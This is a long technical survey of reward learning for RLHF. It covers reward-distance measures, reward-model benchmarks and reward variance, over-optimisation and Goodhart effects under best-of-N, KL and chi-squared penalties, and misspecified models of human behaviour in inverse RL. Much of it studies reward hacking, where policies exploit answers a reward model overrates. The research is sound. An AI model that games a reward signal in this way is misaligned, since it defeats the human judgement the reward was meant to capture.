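They also estimated a STARC distance from samples in a simulated robot-arm task with continuous movement. The estimates ranked four reward functions in the expected order, but the estimate for a shaped copy of the true reward was 0.90, when its actual distance from the true reward is zero. Estimates this noisy can help someone choose between reward functions, but a regret bound based on them would be meaningless. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) deals with measuring distances when samples cover few of the possible steps.

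### What this would take for a language model

Computing a STARC distance requires samples of what each action leads to, an estimate of the fixed policy's values, and the true reward. The first two are fairly easy to get for a language model that gives a single answer. Adding a word to a text always produces the same longer text, so the transitions are known exactly. If the reward model scores only complete answers, the first step of the calculation reduces to subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers. Long conversations are harder because one has to predict users' replies.

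It is less clear which answers should count when measuring the distance between two reward functions. Nearly all possible strings of words are gibberish, so a distance that weights them equally would mostly measure errors in scoring gibberish. A distance restricted to the answers the model gives today could miss bad answers that the learned reward function scores highly but the model does not yet give.

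The scale of the learned reward also matters in RLHF, because training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model. In the earlier example with two possible answers, the best policy gave the better one 65% of the time. If the learned reward is twice as large as the reward in that example, the figure rises to 93%, even though the STARC distance between the two rewards is zero. Engineers can correct for this by adjusting the penalty weight, but only if they notice the difference in scale.

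The largest obstacle is that nobody has the true reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) says that developers therefore usually train a policy and have people judge its output. Human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so both can fail in the same way. As partial substitutes for the true reward, Gleave and colleagues suggest either training a reference reward model on a very large human dataset and measuring distances from it, or grouping reward models made by different methods and trusting the larger groups more. But models trained on comparisons from the same labellers may agree because they share the labellers' mistakes.

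### How developers score reward models

In practice, developers mostly report accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. Measuring accuracy takes little computation. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) needed about 8 minutes to test a typical model with 8 billion parameters on their benchmark, *RewardBench 2*, whereas each policy they trained took two days on 16 graphics processors.

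Accuracy ignores scale, as it should, but it also ignores how far apart the scores are and counts every pair equally. The earlier reward model that badly overrated one worthless answer in 1,000 ranks 99.8% of all pairs correctly, yet any policy that maximises its score will give worthless answers.

By 2024, evidence had built up that a reward model's accuracy is a poor predictor of how well a policy trained on it will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but that policies trained on similarly accurate models varied widely in regret. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after RLHF.

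RewardBench 2 was meant to be harder and more informative than the original RewardBench. It has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions from real users, in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. One area uses questions with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow", and checks whether the reward model avoids strongly favouring one right answer over another. Models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original benchmark.

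Malik and colleagues tested the benchmark's predictions in two ways. The first was best-of-16 sampling, in which a language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one, with no further training. Across 113 reward models, benchmark score and average result had a correlation of 0.87. The second was to train policies with PPO on 17 reward models. The starting policy, from the Tulu family of models, averaged 54.1 on their test tasks.

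| Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine good ones from the Tulu family | 50 to 69 | 48.0 to 53.8 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Three deliberately or unusually poor ones from the Tulu family | 42, 22, 6 | 49.8, 39.7, 20.8 | 56.4, 54.2, 38.0 |
| Two from the Tulu family, trained on different prompts | 67, 66 | 50.0, 49.2 | 57.0, 58.5 |
| Three built on Llama's instruction-tuned model | 69 to 73 | 54.7 to 56.4 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

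Benchmark scores separated the poor reward models from the good ones but did not reliably rank the good ones. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 56. The three Llama-based models had the highest benchmark scores and the best results in best-of-16 sampling, yet barely improved the policy in PPO. Scores on other benchmarks did not predict this either. Malik and colleagues advise developers to use a high-scoring reward model's training recipe on a model from their own policy's family, instead of using the finished reward model.

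### Reward variance

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers one reason why accuracy can predict best-of-16 results but not PPO results. Picking the best of several answers depends only on how the reward model ranks them, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. PPO and similar methods also depend on how far apart the scores are. They make answers that score above the policy's average more likely, so the training signal is weak when the policy's usual answers all score about the same.

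Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, it is

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\big[(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

Suppose a policy gives two answers equally often. One reward model scores them 0.50 and 0.51, and another scores them 0 and 1. Both rank the answers correctly, but the variance is 0.000025 for the first and 0.25 for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to $\mathrm{Var}^{-1/3}$, averaged over the training prompts. The lower limit on training time is therefore about 22 times higher for the first reward model. (Multiplying all scores by a constant would change the variance too, so comparisons only make sense after putting reward models on a common scale.)

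They also prove, for a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train the policy arbitrarily more slowly than one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model succeeds by giving a high score to one good answer that the policy already sometimes produces. Because reward variance depends on the policy, the best reward model for one policy can be useless for another.

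To test this, they used an existing reward model as the "true" reward and trained five others on its judgements, varying the share of training pairs that came from the policy's own answers. A sixth ranked answers exactly as the true reward did but gave them scores that were closer together. They then used each reward model to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. After one pass through the data, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with an average of the two. The sixth reward model, though perfectly accurate, did much worse than the less accurate ones. At first, some learned rewards worked better than training on the true reward, but their advantage did not last.

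These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of them built to have high accuracy and low variance, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not be typical. High variance alone is not enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest increase in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not improve.

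### Newer scores

Several recent papers try to improve accuracy as a measure instead of replacing it. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some ranking mistakes are harmless or even help training, and weights mistakes by the harm they do. The adjusted score usually predicted results better across three families of language models, but the correlation could still be weak.

*R-Align* (2026) studies reward models that write out reasons before judging. The accuracy of their verdicts was a weak predictor of the trained policy's performance. A score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.947 with the policy's results on one dataset, perhaps because a model that is right for bad reasons is more likely to misjudge new answers.

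How well accuracy predicts policy quality also depends on the test questions. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies on 17 reward models using prompts in many languages. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on another, CARE, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) similarly reports that its own questions, about individual users' preferences, predict policy quality much better than other benchmarks do. Researchers who introduce a benchmark also choose the tasks used to test it, so people with no benchmark of their own should repeat these comparisons.

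### What a good measure would have to predict

Developers want to know how much true reward a policy will earn after a particular course of training. This depends not only on the reward model but also on the starting policy, the algorithm, the penalty weight and the length of training. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues, 2026) makes the dependence explicit for the case where training finds the exact optimum. The optimal policy weights each answer by $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the answer's score and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. When $\lambda$ is 0.2, scoring 1 point higher than another answer multiplies an answer's relative weight by 148, and errors in its score matter correspondingly more. A low average error on the starting model's answers therefore guarantees little about the trained policy.

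Higuchi and colleagues instead compare the true reward earned by the learned policy with that earned by a target policy. They bound the difference, but only for a mathematical model in which inputs are normally distributed and the reward depends on a single hidden feature. Nobody could compute the ideal weights for a real reward model, because they depend on the true reward.

A developer choosing a reward model can use a score that is right on average, even if it occasionally fails, but certifying a model as safe requires a limit that covers the mirages, which an average can hide. STARC provides such a limit, but it covers every pair of policies, including many that training would never reach. Skalse and colleagues call their definition of regret "fairly strong" and suggest that a weaker one could lead to a more permissive distance.

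To test a proposed measure fairly, researchers would fix its formula in advance and apply it to reward models from several families, including some with a deliberate flaw that the usual test pairs do not reveal. They would then train policies with different algorithms and penalty weights, and have people who supplied none of the training data judge the results. The measure would be worth using only if it predicted that the three Llama-based reward models would fail in PPO but do well in best-of-16 sampling.

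## Does an accurate reward model lead to a good policy?

A reward model can be right about almost every answer and still lead to a bad policy, as in the earlier example of one overrated answer in 1,000. That example is for a policy that always gives the top-scoring answer. Under weaker optimisation, the harm depends on how thorough the search for high-scoring answers is.

### Choosing the best of many answers

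Best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, is the easiest case to calculate. Suppose the true values of answers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The reward model scores 9,999 of every 10,000 answers correctly, but gives the remaining one, which is worthless, the top score of 1. The probability that the $N$ answers include at least one of these worthless answers is $1-0.9999^N$, and if they do, a worthless answer is selected.

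| Answers to choose from | Chance of picking an overrated answer | Average score | Average true worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Choosing from more answers helps up to about 100. Beyond that, the score still rises slowly, but the true worth collapses. The usual accuracy test would do little to reveal this, because 1,000 fresh pairs would probably include no overrated answers.

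In 2022 Skalse and co-authors gave this kind of failure a formal definition. Let $J$ be a policy's expected true reward and $\hat J$ its expected reward according to the learned function. The learned function is *hackable* on a set of policies if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$\hat J(\pi')>\hat J(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi')<J(\pi)$$

Going from 100 answers to 1,000 is a change of this kind. If engineers allowed only 1, 10 or 100 answers, the same reward model would not be hackable. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that nearly every imperfect reward function is hackable once every possible policy is allowed. The definition therefore does not separate good reward models from bad ones. Engineers need to know how far they can optimise before the true reward starts to fall.

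### Looking for the turning point

Finding that point with human judges is expensive because people have to assess the policy repeatedly during training. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton introduced a cheaper design, which Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) describe in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A large "gold" reward model replaces the human judges and supplies the comparisons used to train a smaller reward model. A policy then trains on the smaller model. Since the gold model can score any answer, researchers can follow both models' scores throughout. Gao et al. saw the gold score rise and then fall, and they named the effect over-optimisation.

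A gold model is still a neural network, and its scores are probably more regular than the judgements of a group of people. The curve's general shape is therefore more likely to hold for human feedback than the exact point where it turns.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, needed no stand-in because they used questions with known answers. In one test, a small language model, Phi-3-Mini, wrote 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems, and a reward model chose among them. Compared with having the language model give one answer, accuracy was 5.6% lower with the smallest of four reward models and 13.1% higher with the largest. As the number of answers increased, accuracy with the smallest reward model first rose and then fell.

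Over-optimisation can also happen without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues had left open whether DPO, which doesn't use one, over-optimises, and later experiments found that it does. In Ackermann and colleagues' summarising task, the policy trained with DPO got worse when they trained it for longer.

### Answers that the data do not cover

How much damage a reward model's errors can do depends on how far the policy has moved. Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the reward model's mean squared error on the starting model's answers. For any policy $\pi$, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits the average error on the policy's own answers:

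$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big|\hat r(y)-r(y)\big|\ \le\ \sqrt{C(\pi)\,\varepsilon^2},\qquad C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ is 1 for the starting model $\pi_0$, and 100 for a policy that spreads its choices evenly over 1% of the starting model's answers. In the example above, $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001 and picking the best of 10,000 answers gives a coefficient of about 4,700, so the average error can be at most 0.68. The actual average error is 0.63, which is close to this bound.

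Collecting more data does not necessarily help, because the new data may cover the same answers as the old. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that a reward model fitted by maximum likelihood becomes accurate on the kinds of comparison in the data. It also constructs a problem with four actions in which a policy that maximises the fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons people make.

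A smaller example shows how this can happen. People compare answers A and B thousands of times, but compare C with A only once. C's true reward is 1 lower than A's, so under the Bradley–Terry model there is a 27% chance that the one person who compares them prefers C. If that happens, the best fit puts C far above A, and a policy that maximises the score always gives C. More comparisons of A with B would not correct this. The reward model still does very well on held-out data, because C hardly ever appears there.

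Zhu and colleagues fix this with a pessimistic estimate. Their algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and values each policy by the lowest reward that any of these functions gives it, measured relative to a common reference answer. After a single comparison, functions that rate C well below A still fit the data tolerably well, so C gets a low value and the policy stays with A. Lazzati and Metelli similarly plan for the worst reward function, but they do so because several candidates remain even with unlimited data, whereas the problem here is too little data.

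With pessimism, regret after $n$ comparisons shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, provided the data cover the best policy well, even if they don't cover the bad ones. No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

The guarantee is weak for policies that favour answers the starting model rarely gives. If the starting model gives a brilliant answer once in a billion tries, a policy that always gives it has a coverage coefficient of a billion, and the guarantee is useless for that policy. A pessimistic method would therefore tend to pass over surprises like AlphaGo's move, and finding them is much of the reason for optimising a reward.

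Zhu and colleagues' proofs also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. When the reward model is a large neural network, nobody can list all the reward functions that fit the data nearly as well as the best one. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model may serve as a rough substitute for such a list.

### Whether the usual penalty is strong enough

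The usual KL penalty grows with the logarithm of how much more probable an answer has become, but the possible damage grows much faster. Choosing the best of 10,000 answers instead of the best of 100 raises the KL divergence only from 3.6 to about 8.2, but it multiplies the coverage coefficient by more than 90.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, propose the chi-squared divergence instead, which charges for the ratio of the probabilities. If $\lambda$ is the penalty weight, an answer that has become 1,000 times as likely costs $6.9\lambda$ under the KL penalty and about $500\lambda$ under the chi-squared one. The best policy under the KL penalty is the exponential one from the derivation of DPO. Under the chi-squared penalty, it is

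$$\pi_{\chi^2}(y)=\pi_0(y)\,\max\left\{0,\ \frac{\hat r(y)-c}{\lambda}\right\}$$

The constant $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability grows exponentially with its score under the first penalty, but only in proportion to its score under the second.

They illustrate the difference with a starting model that gives a safe answer, worth ½, half the time. Two other answers each appear about once in 2,000 tries. One is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, as is everything else the model writes. With 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data, in which case the learner cannot tell which one is good. Suppose it guesses wrong and gives the worthless one a score of 1. The table shows how often each policy gives the safe answer and the overrated one.

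| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | KL: safe | KL: overrated | Chi-squared: safe | Chi-squared: overrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.2% | 75% | 0.1% |
| 0.14 | 94% | 3% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.1 | 87% | 13% | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| 0.05 | 4% | 96% | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 100% | 97% | 3% |

A KL penalty works reasonably well here if engineers happen to choose a weight near 0.14. But halving the weight from 0.1 to 0.05 turns a mostly safe policy into one that nearly always gives the worthless answer, and engineers would not notice this without access to the true reward. The chi-squared policy stays safe throughout the lower part of the table. Huang, Zhan and colleagues also give a more elaborate example in which no KL weight works well.

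Their algorithm needs only a small change to DPO. DPO uses the logarithm of the probability ratio as the implied reward, while the new method uses the ratio plus its logarithm and limits extreme values. They prove that its regret against any policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, so the data need not cover all the others. However, the bound contains the factor $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the range of possible rewards, and this is about 22,000 when $R = 5$. The factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model, under which nearly unanimous choices reveal little about the size of a reward gap.

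They also prove that no method can give such a guarantee when preferences do not come from a reward function. In that case, data that cover the best policy are not enough, because whether a policy is preferred depends on which other policies it is compared with.

### Stopping best-of-$N$ from going too far

The same idea works without any further training. Huang, Block and colleagues first worked out how much regret best-of-$N$ sampling can have against a target policy with coverage coefficient $C^*$. Leaving out constants and logarithms, and with rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is

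$$\frac{C^*}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term falls as $N$ grows because a larger sample is more likely to contain an answer as good as the target's. The second rises because the sample is also more likely to contain an answer that the reward model scores too highly. They prove that this growth can occur by constructing cases in which regret increases at the rate of the second term. With $C^*=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the two terms balance at about 460 answers.

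Even with the ideal $N$, best-of-$N$ makes poor use of a more accurate reward model. If $\varepsilon$ falls to a tenth of its value, so does the best guarantee any method could offer, but the guarantee for best-of-$N$ only falls to about a fifth. This is because raising $N$ improves the search but also removes the only restraint on it.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two. It draws a large sample, uses it to estimate the constant $c$ in the chi-squared formula, and then accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds $c$. In the example with one overrated answer in 10,000, setting $\lambda$ to 0.0002 makes the top-scoring answers 100 times as likely as before. The policy then gives an overrated answer 1% of the time, and its answers have an average true worth of 0.98. This equals the best result in the first table but, unlike that result,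 does not get worse as the sample grows.

The experiments only partly support the theory. On the school mathematics problems, the new method turned the 5.6% loss with the smallest reward model into a 0.9% gain. With the largest reward model it gained 12.4%, slightly less than best-of-8,192. Many of the differences across the tests were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the new method, because the researchers used its best $\lambda$ but kept $N$ fixed for best-of-$N$. They suspect that tasks with only right and wrong answers are too easy to reveal the weakness of best-of-$N$.

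### When errors can be enormous

So far, the scores of overrated answers have stayed within a limited range. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers scores without a limit. It defines the learned reward as $U=V+X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the error, and distinguishes two cases by how quickly large errors become rare. The error distribution is light-tailed if the chance of an error above $t$ falls at least exponentially as $t$ grows, as it does for the bell curve, and heavy-tailed if the chance falls more slowly.

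If the reward model's errors have heavy tails, a policy can raise its learned reward by any amount with almost no KL penalty. Suppose the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$. A policy copies the starting model except that once in 100,000 tries it gives an answer with an error above 1,000,000. This raises the average learned reward by more than 10, at a KL divergence of about 0.0003. The policy's other answers are unchanged, so people gain nothing. If errors followed the standard bell curve instead, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of at least 50.

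Kwa and colleagues call the first outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They prove that such policies exist but don't show that training finds them. They think it more likely that ordinary training with a fixed penalty weight would move the policy far from the starting model and possibly also raise the true reward. Limiting the range of the reward rules the problem out, but it is a poor solution where extreme outcomes matter. An agent that trades shares, for example, would then ignore very large losses.

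The reassuring half of their theory covers light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty then raises it without limit too. But independence is a strong condition, and it is not enough that errors average zero for answers of every quality. Suppose the reward model judges excellent and terrible answers perfectly but makes large random errors about mediocre ones, whose true reward lies between −1 and 1. Among answers with very high scores, nearly all are mediocre ones with lucky errors, so the average true reward levels off although much better answers exist. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. With their numbers it works out at 1, because the luckiest mediocre answers come increasingly from the top of that range.)

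To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers roughly followed a bell curve. They also used a search algorithm to find strings of text with unusually high scores. The best string was so improbable that a policy giving it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chatbot but would raise average reward by only about 0.02. These results are evidence against heavy tails, though a more powerful search might find strings that raise reward more for the same divergence.

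If errors are light-tailed, the falling curves that Gao and co-authors observed need another explanation. Kwa and colleagues think errors and true reward are not independent, because the features that make a reward model overrate an answer may also make the answer worse. Padding could be an example, if a reward model scores long answers as more thorough and readers find them tiresome. They add that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

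### Correcting the reward model during training

Engineers can try to keep the reward model accurate on the policy's outputs as they change, instead of restricting how much the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues did this directly, by collecting new comparisons. Ackermann and colleagues looked for a way to do it with the existing comparisons.

Their argument starts from the fact that a reward model usually cannot represent human judgement exactly. It has to compromise, and maximum likelihood makes the compromise that best suits the starting model's answers. Once the policy has changed, a different compromise would be better, and even unlimited data from the starting model will not produce it. The standard remedy is importance weighting. Each old comparison counts in proportion to how likely the current policy $\pi$ is to produce that pair:

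$$w=\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)\,\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+\mid x)\,\pi_0(y^-\mid x)}$$

If both answers have become ten times as likely, their comparison counts 100 times as much. The researchers train the policy for a while, refit the reward model with these weights, and repeat. They also compute the KL penalty relative to the latest policy instead of the original one.

In the main test, a language model with 1 billion parameters summarised Reddit posts, and a gold model compared its summaries with reference summaries. The model's summaries won 63% of comparisons after ordinary PPO training and 74% after three rounds of the new method. With GPT-4.1 nano as both labeller and judge, the figures were 57% and 70%.

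It is less clear that the weights caused the improvement. In a breakdown based on a single training run, PPO's win rate was 59.6%, and moving the reference point of the KL penalty, without refitting the reward model, raised it to 67.5%. The full method reached 71.7%, so about two-thirds of the gain came without reweighting. The weights were also nearly equal. Raw importance weights vary wildly for long texts, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a trillion into 1.03.

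A more basic limit is that reweighting only changes how much the comparisons people have already made count in training the reward model. If the overrated answer never appeared in the data, no choice of weights will correct its score.

Higuchi and colleagues analyze a similar kind of weighting theoretically, for a reward that depends on one hidden feature. They recommend using mild weights until the network has found that feature and only then sharpening the policy, because strong weights early on would make the network concentrate on a few misleading examples. When the reward has an ordinary rounded peak and the weights are based on observed rewards, halving $\lambda$ to sharpen the policy takes at least 45 times as much data to keep the sampling-error part of their bound from growing. If the weights come from a learned reward instead, errors in that reward affect how much each example counts,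 and the bound gets worse.

### An old problem with new features

Someone who thinks existing theory is enough can point out that none of these remedies began with reward learning. Statisticians have used importance weights for distribution shift since at least 2000. Pessimism and coverage coefficients come from offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour without trying anything new.

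The comparison with supervised learning is the weaker half of this objection. Spammers change their habits for their own reasons, and a programmer can collect some of the new messages before refitting the filter. But a policy moves towards whatever the reward model overrates. If engineers correct one error, the policy moves towards another, so they cannot know in advance which answers to collect. Huang, Zhan and colleagues distinguish over-optimisation from overfitting for this reason. A test on fresh data from the same source reveals overfitting, but over-optimisation depends on what people would have said about answers they were never shown.

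In offline reinforcement learning, the agent also picks actions whose value it has overestimated, and the theory of pessimism was developed to prevent this. The problem is therefore a weak argument for giving reward learning a separate theory.

An offline agent's records contain actual rewards, and if engineers later let it act, they can measure the reward it earns. Comparisons record only which answer people chose, which is why the factor $e^{2R}$ appears in the bounds. Deploying a policy learned from comparisons produces more human judgements but never the true reward. Every guarantee in this section also assumes that those judgements follow the Bradley–Terry model or that the reward model has a small error to begin with. Pessimism protects against answers that people have rarely compared, but not against answers that they have compared many times and consistently overrated.

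### Predicting when to stop

With a useful theory, engineers could work out in advance how far they can optimise a given reward model. The formulas above nearly make this possible, but they depend on $\varepsilon^2$, which nobody can measure without the true reward. Rare errors that matter a great deal may also not appear in any sample of reasonable size.

Researchers could test the formulas with a gold model. They would build several reward models with the same accuracy on held-out pairs, and give each a known number of overrated answers, some common and some very rare. They would use the coverage coefficients to predict where the true reward should start to fall, then train policies to check the predictions. The test should include KL and chi-squared penalties, with equal effort spent on tuning each, and a version that spends the money on fresh comparisons instead.

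They would then repeat the experiment with human labellers and have a separate group with more time and expertise judge the results. If the predictions held in both versions, offline reinforcement learning would already contain most of the theory needed for this kind of distribution shift. If they held with the gold model but failed with the human labellers, the most likely cause would be the assumption about how people choose.

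## What happens when the model of human behaviour is wrong?

The theorems on ambiguity and over-optimisation mostly assume that the behavioural model is exactly right. Real people forget things, give in to temptation and misjudge the odds, so any simple model is somewhat wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the model and the reward cannot be learned together from behaviour alone, however much of it is observed.

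### Wants and mistakes

A man sets his alarm for six every night and presses the snooze button until seven every morning. At least four explanations fit:

| Explanation | What he wants | How he acts on it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | To set the alarm at night and ignore it in the morning | He picks whatever he wants most |
| Perfect perversity | To do neither of these things | He picks whatever he wants least |
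| Habit | Nothing | He follows a fixed routine |
| Weak will | To get up at six | He plans well at night and gives in to tiredness in the morning |

The explanations predict the same behaviour, but the right way to help depends on which one is true. A household robot should open the curtains at six if the man is weak-willed, and let him sleep if he is perfectly rational.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward function and the planner $p$ turns a reward function into behaviour, with whatever biases the person has. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R)=\pi$. The first three explanations in the table can fit any behaviour. A perfectly rational planner fits if $R$ gives 1 to whatever the person does in each situation and 0 to everything else. A perfectly perverse planner, which picks the action with the lowest reward, fits if the sign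 of that reward function is reversed. The habit planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward, so it fits with every reward function.

Watching people in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity that remains when the behavioural model is known, but it does not help here, because each of these explanations can be extended to fit whatever the man does elsewhere. A helper who assumes nothing about the planner can do little better than guess. Suppose there are two actions with rewards between −1 and 1. Choosing the worse action loses at most 2, and tossing a coin limits the expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, which states that any policy has at least half of the largest possible regret under some reward function that fits the observed behaviour.

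Scientists usually deal with rival explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair, and argue as follows:

1. A program that contains a fitting pair can produce the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward, which takes one short instruction. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
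2. A program that contains the behaviour needs only a few more lines to produce any of the first three explanations. They are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, an irrelevant number (the last digits of people's social security numbers) changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Details like these probably add a lot of information that the behaviour does not contain.

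The third step is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that judgements of what is rational differ between cultures, and that people change their own answers when the order of the questions changes. But even if the conjecture were false, simplicity would fail to identify the right reward. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward takes almost no extra code, so a model of a man who wants to get up is hardly simpler than a model of a man who wants to stay in bed but plans to get the opposite of what he wants. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for any programming language that can express such basic operations briefly.

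*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post on an online forum, points out that two theories in physics with identical predictions are interchangeable in practice. The choice between two accounts of a person's wants matters even when their predictions are identical, because a helper has to act on one of them.

The man could say that he wants to get up, but speaking is also behaviour, and a learner needs some reason to treat it as sincere. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs, not derived from observation, about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People make them constantly, and often agree about who is being irrational. Economists and machine learning researchers still mostly use a strong assumption. Rawat and Rust's August 2026 survey describes both fields as assuming that people maximise expected reward,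 given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann consider even the noisy version of this assumption too strong and simplicity too weak, and hope that something in between will be enough.

The theorem therefore does not rule out reward learning, but it means that more data cannot replace the assumption about how people behave. Engineers have to choose an assumption and accept the errors it causes.

### Which errors do no harm

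*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) analyses these errors by comparing two behavioural models. People actually behave according to $g$, so someone with the target reward $R^*$ shows the behaviour $g(R^*)$. The learning algorithm assumes $f$ and finds a reward function $R_h$ with $f(R_h)=g(R^*)$. The assumed model is robust to this mistake if every such $R_h$ is close enough to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ leads to a close enough reward function when it is correct, and that it can account for any behaviour $g$ produces.

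They first used two strict standards of "close enough": the same best policies, or the same ranking of all policies.

| Assumed model | Errors that leave the best policies right | Errors that leave the whole ranking right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, as long as people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | Only a wrong value of $\beta$, the person's reliability |
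| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong value of $\alpha$, the weight of the entropy bonus |

The Boltzmann model does well on the first standard because an observer who uses it infers that the most common action is the best. Suppose the person steering the robot vacuum turns right 60% of the time, whatever the rooms are worth. With $\beta=1$, the observer would infer that turning right is worth only 0.41 more than turning left. If the real difference is 4, this estimate is far too low, but the observer still correctly infers that turning right is better. A wrong $\beta$ multiplies every inferred difference by the same number, so it doesn't change the ranking.

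The results in the table assume that the observer knows the discount factor and the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the three models is robust to an error in either.

### A person who is less patient than the model assumes

Estimates of how fast people discount the future vary widely, and engineers often pick a discount factor somewhat arbitrarily. Suppose the observer assumes 0.9, but the person steering the vacuum discounts by 0.8. The small room is worth 5 and the large room 10. The observer knows the small room's value and that $\beta=0.25$, but has to infer the large room's value. To this person, turning right is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, so they turn right 68% of the time. The observer correctly infers the value of 8 for turning right, but divides it by 0.9 and concludes that the large room is worth 8.89.

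The learned reward reproduces the 68% exactly, so no test on fresh demonstrations from this house would reveal a problem. In other houses the large room may be further away:

| Steps of delay before the large room | Worth to the person | Worth according to the observer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 5.1 | 6.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| 5 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 4.7 |

With a delay of four or five steps, the person would rather have the small room cleaned, but the robot heads for the large one. At five steps, this leaves the person 1.7 worse off.

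In the original house, the robot makes no such mistake. More generally, a robot that plans in the same environment with the observer's wrong discount factor picks the actions that a Boltzmann-rational person chose most often, because the errors in the reward and the discount factor cancel out. They stop cancelling when the environment changes or when someone uses the learned reward with a different discount factor.

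The damage can be far greater if the observer knows less about the reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) replace the strict standards with a STARC distance, halved here so that it runs from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for the opposite one. Two unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. They prove that if a model is unaffected by potential shaping, as all three standard models are, even the smallest error in the discount factor can lead to a distance of 0.5 or more, except in environments where actions have no effect.

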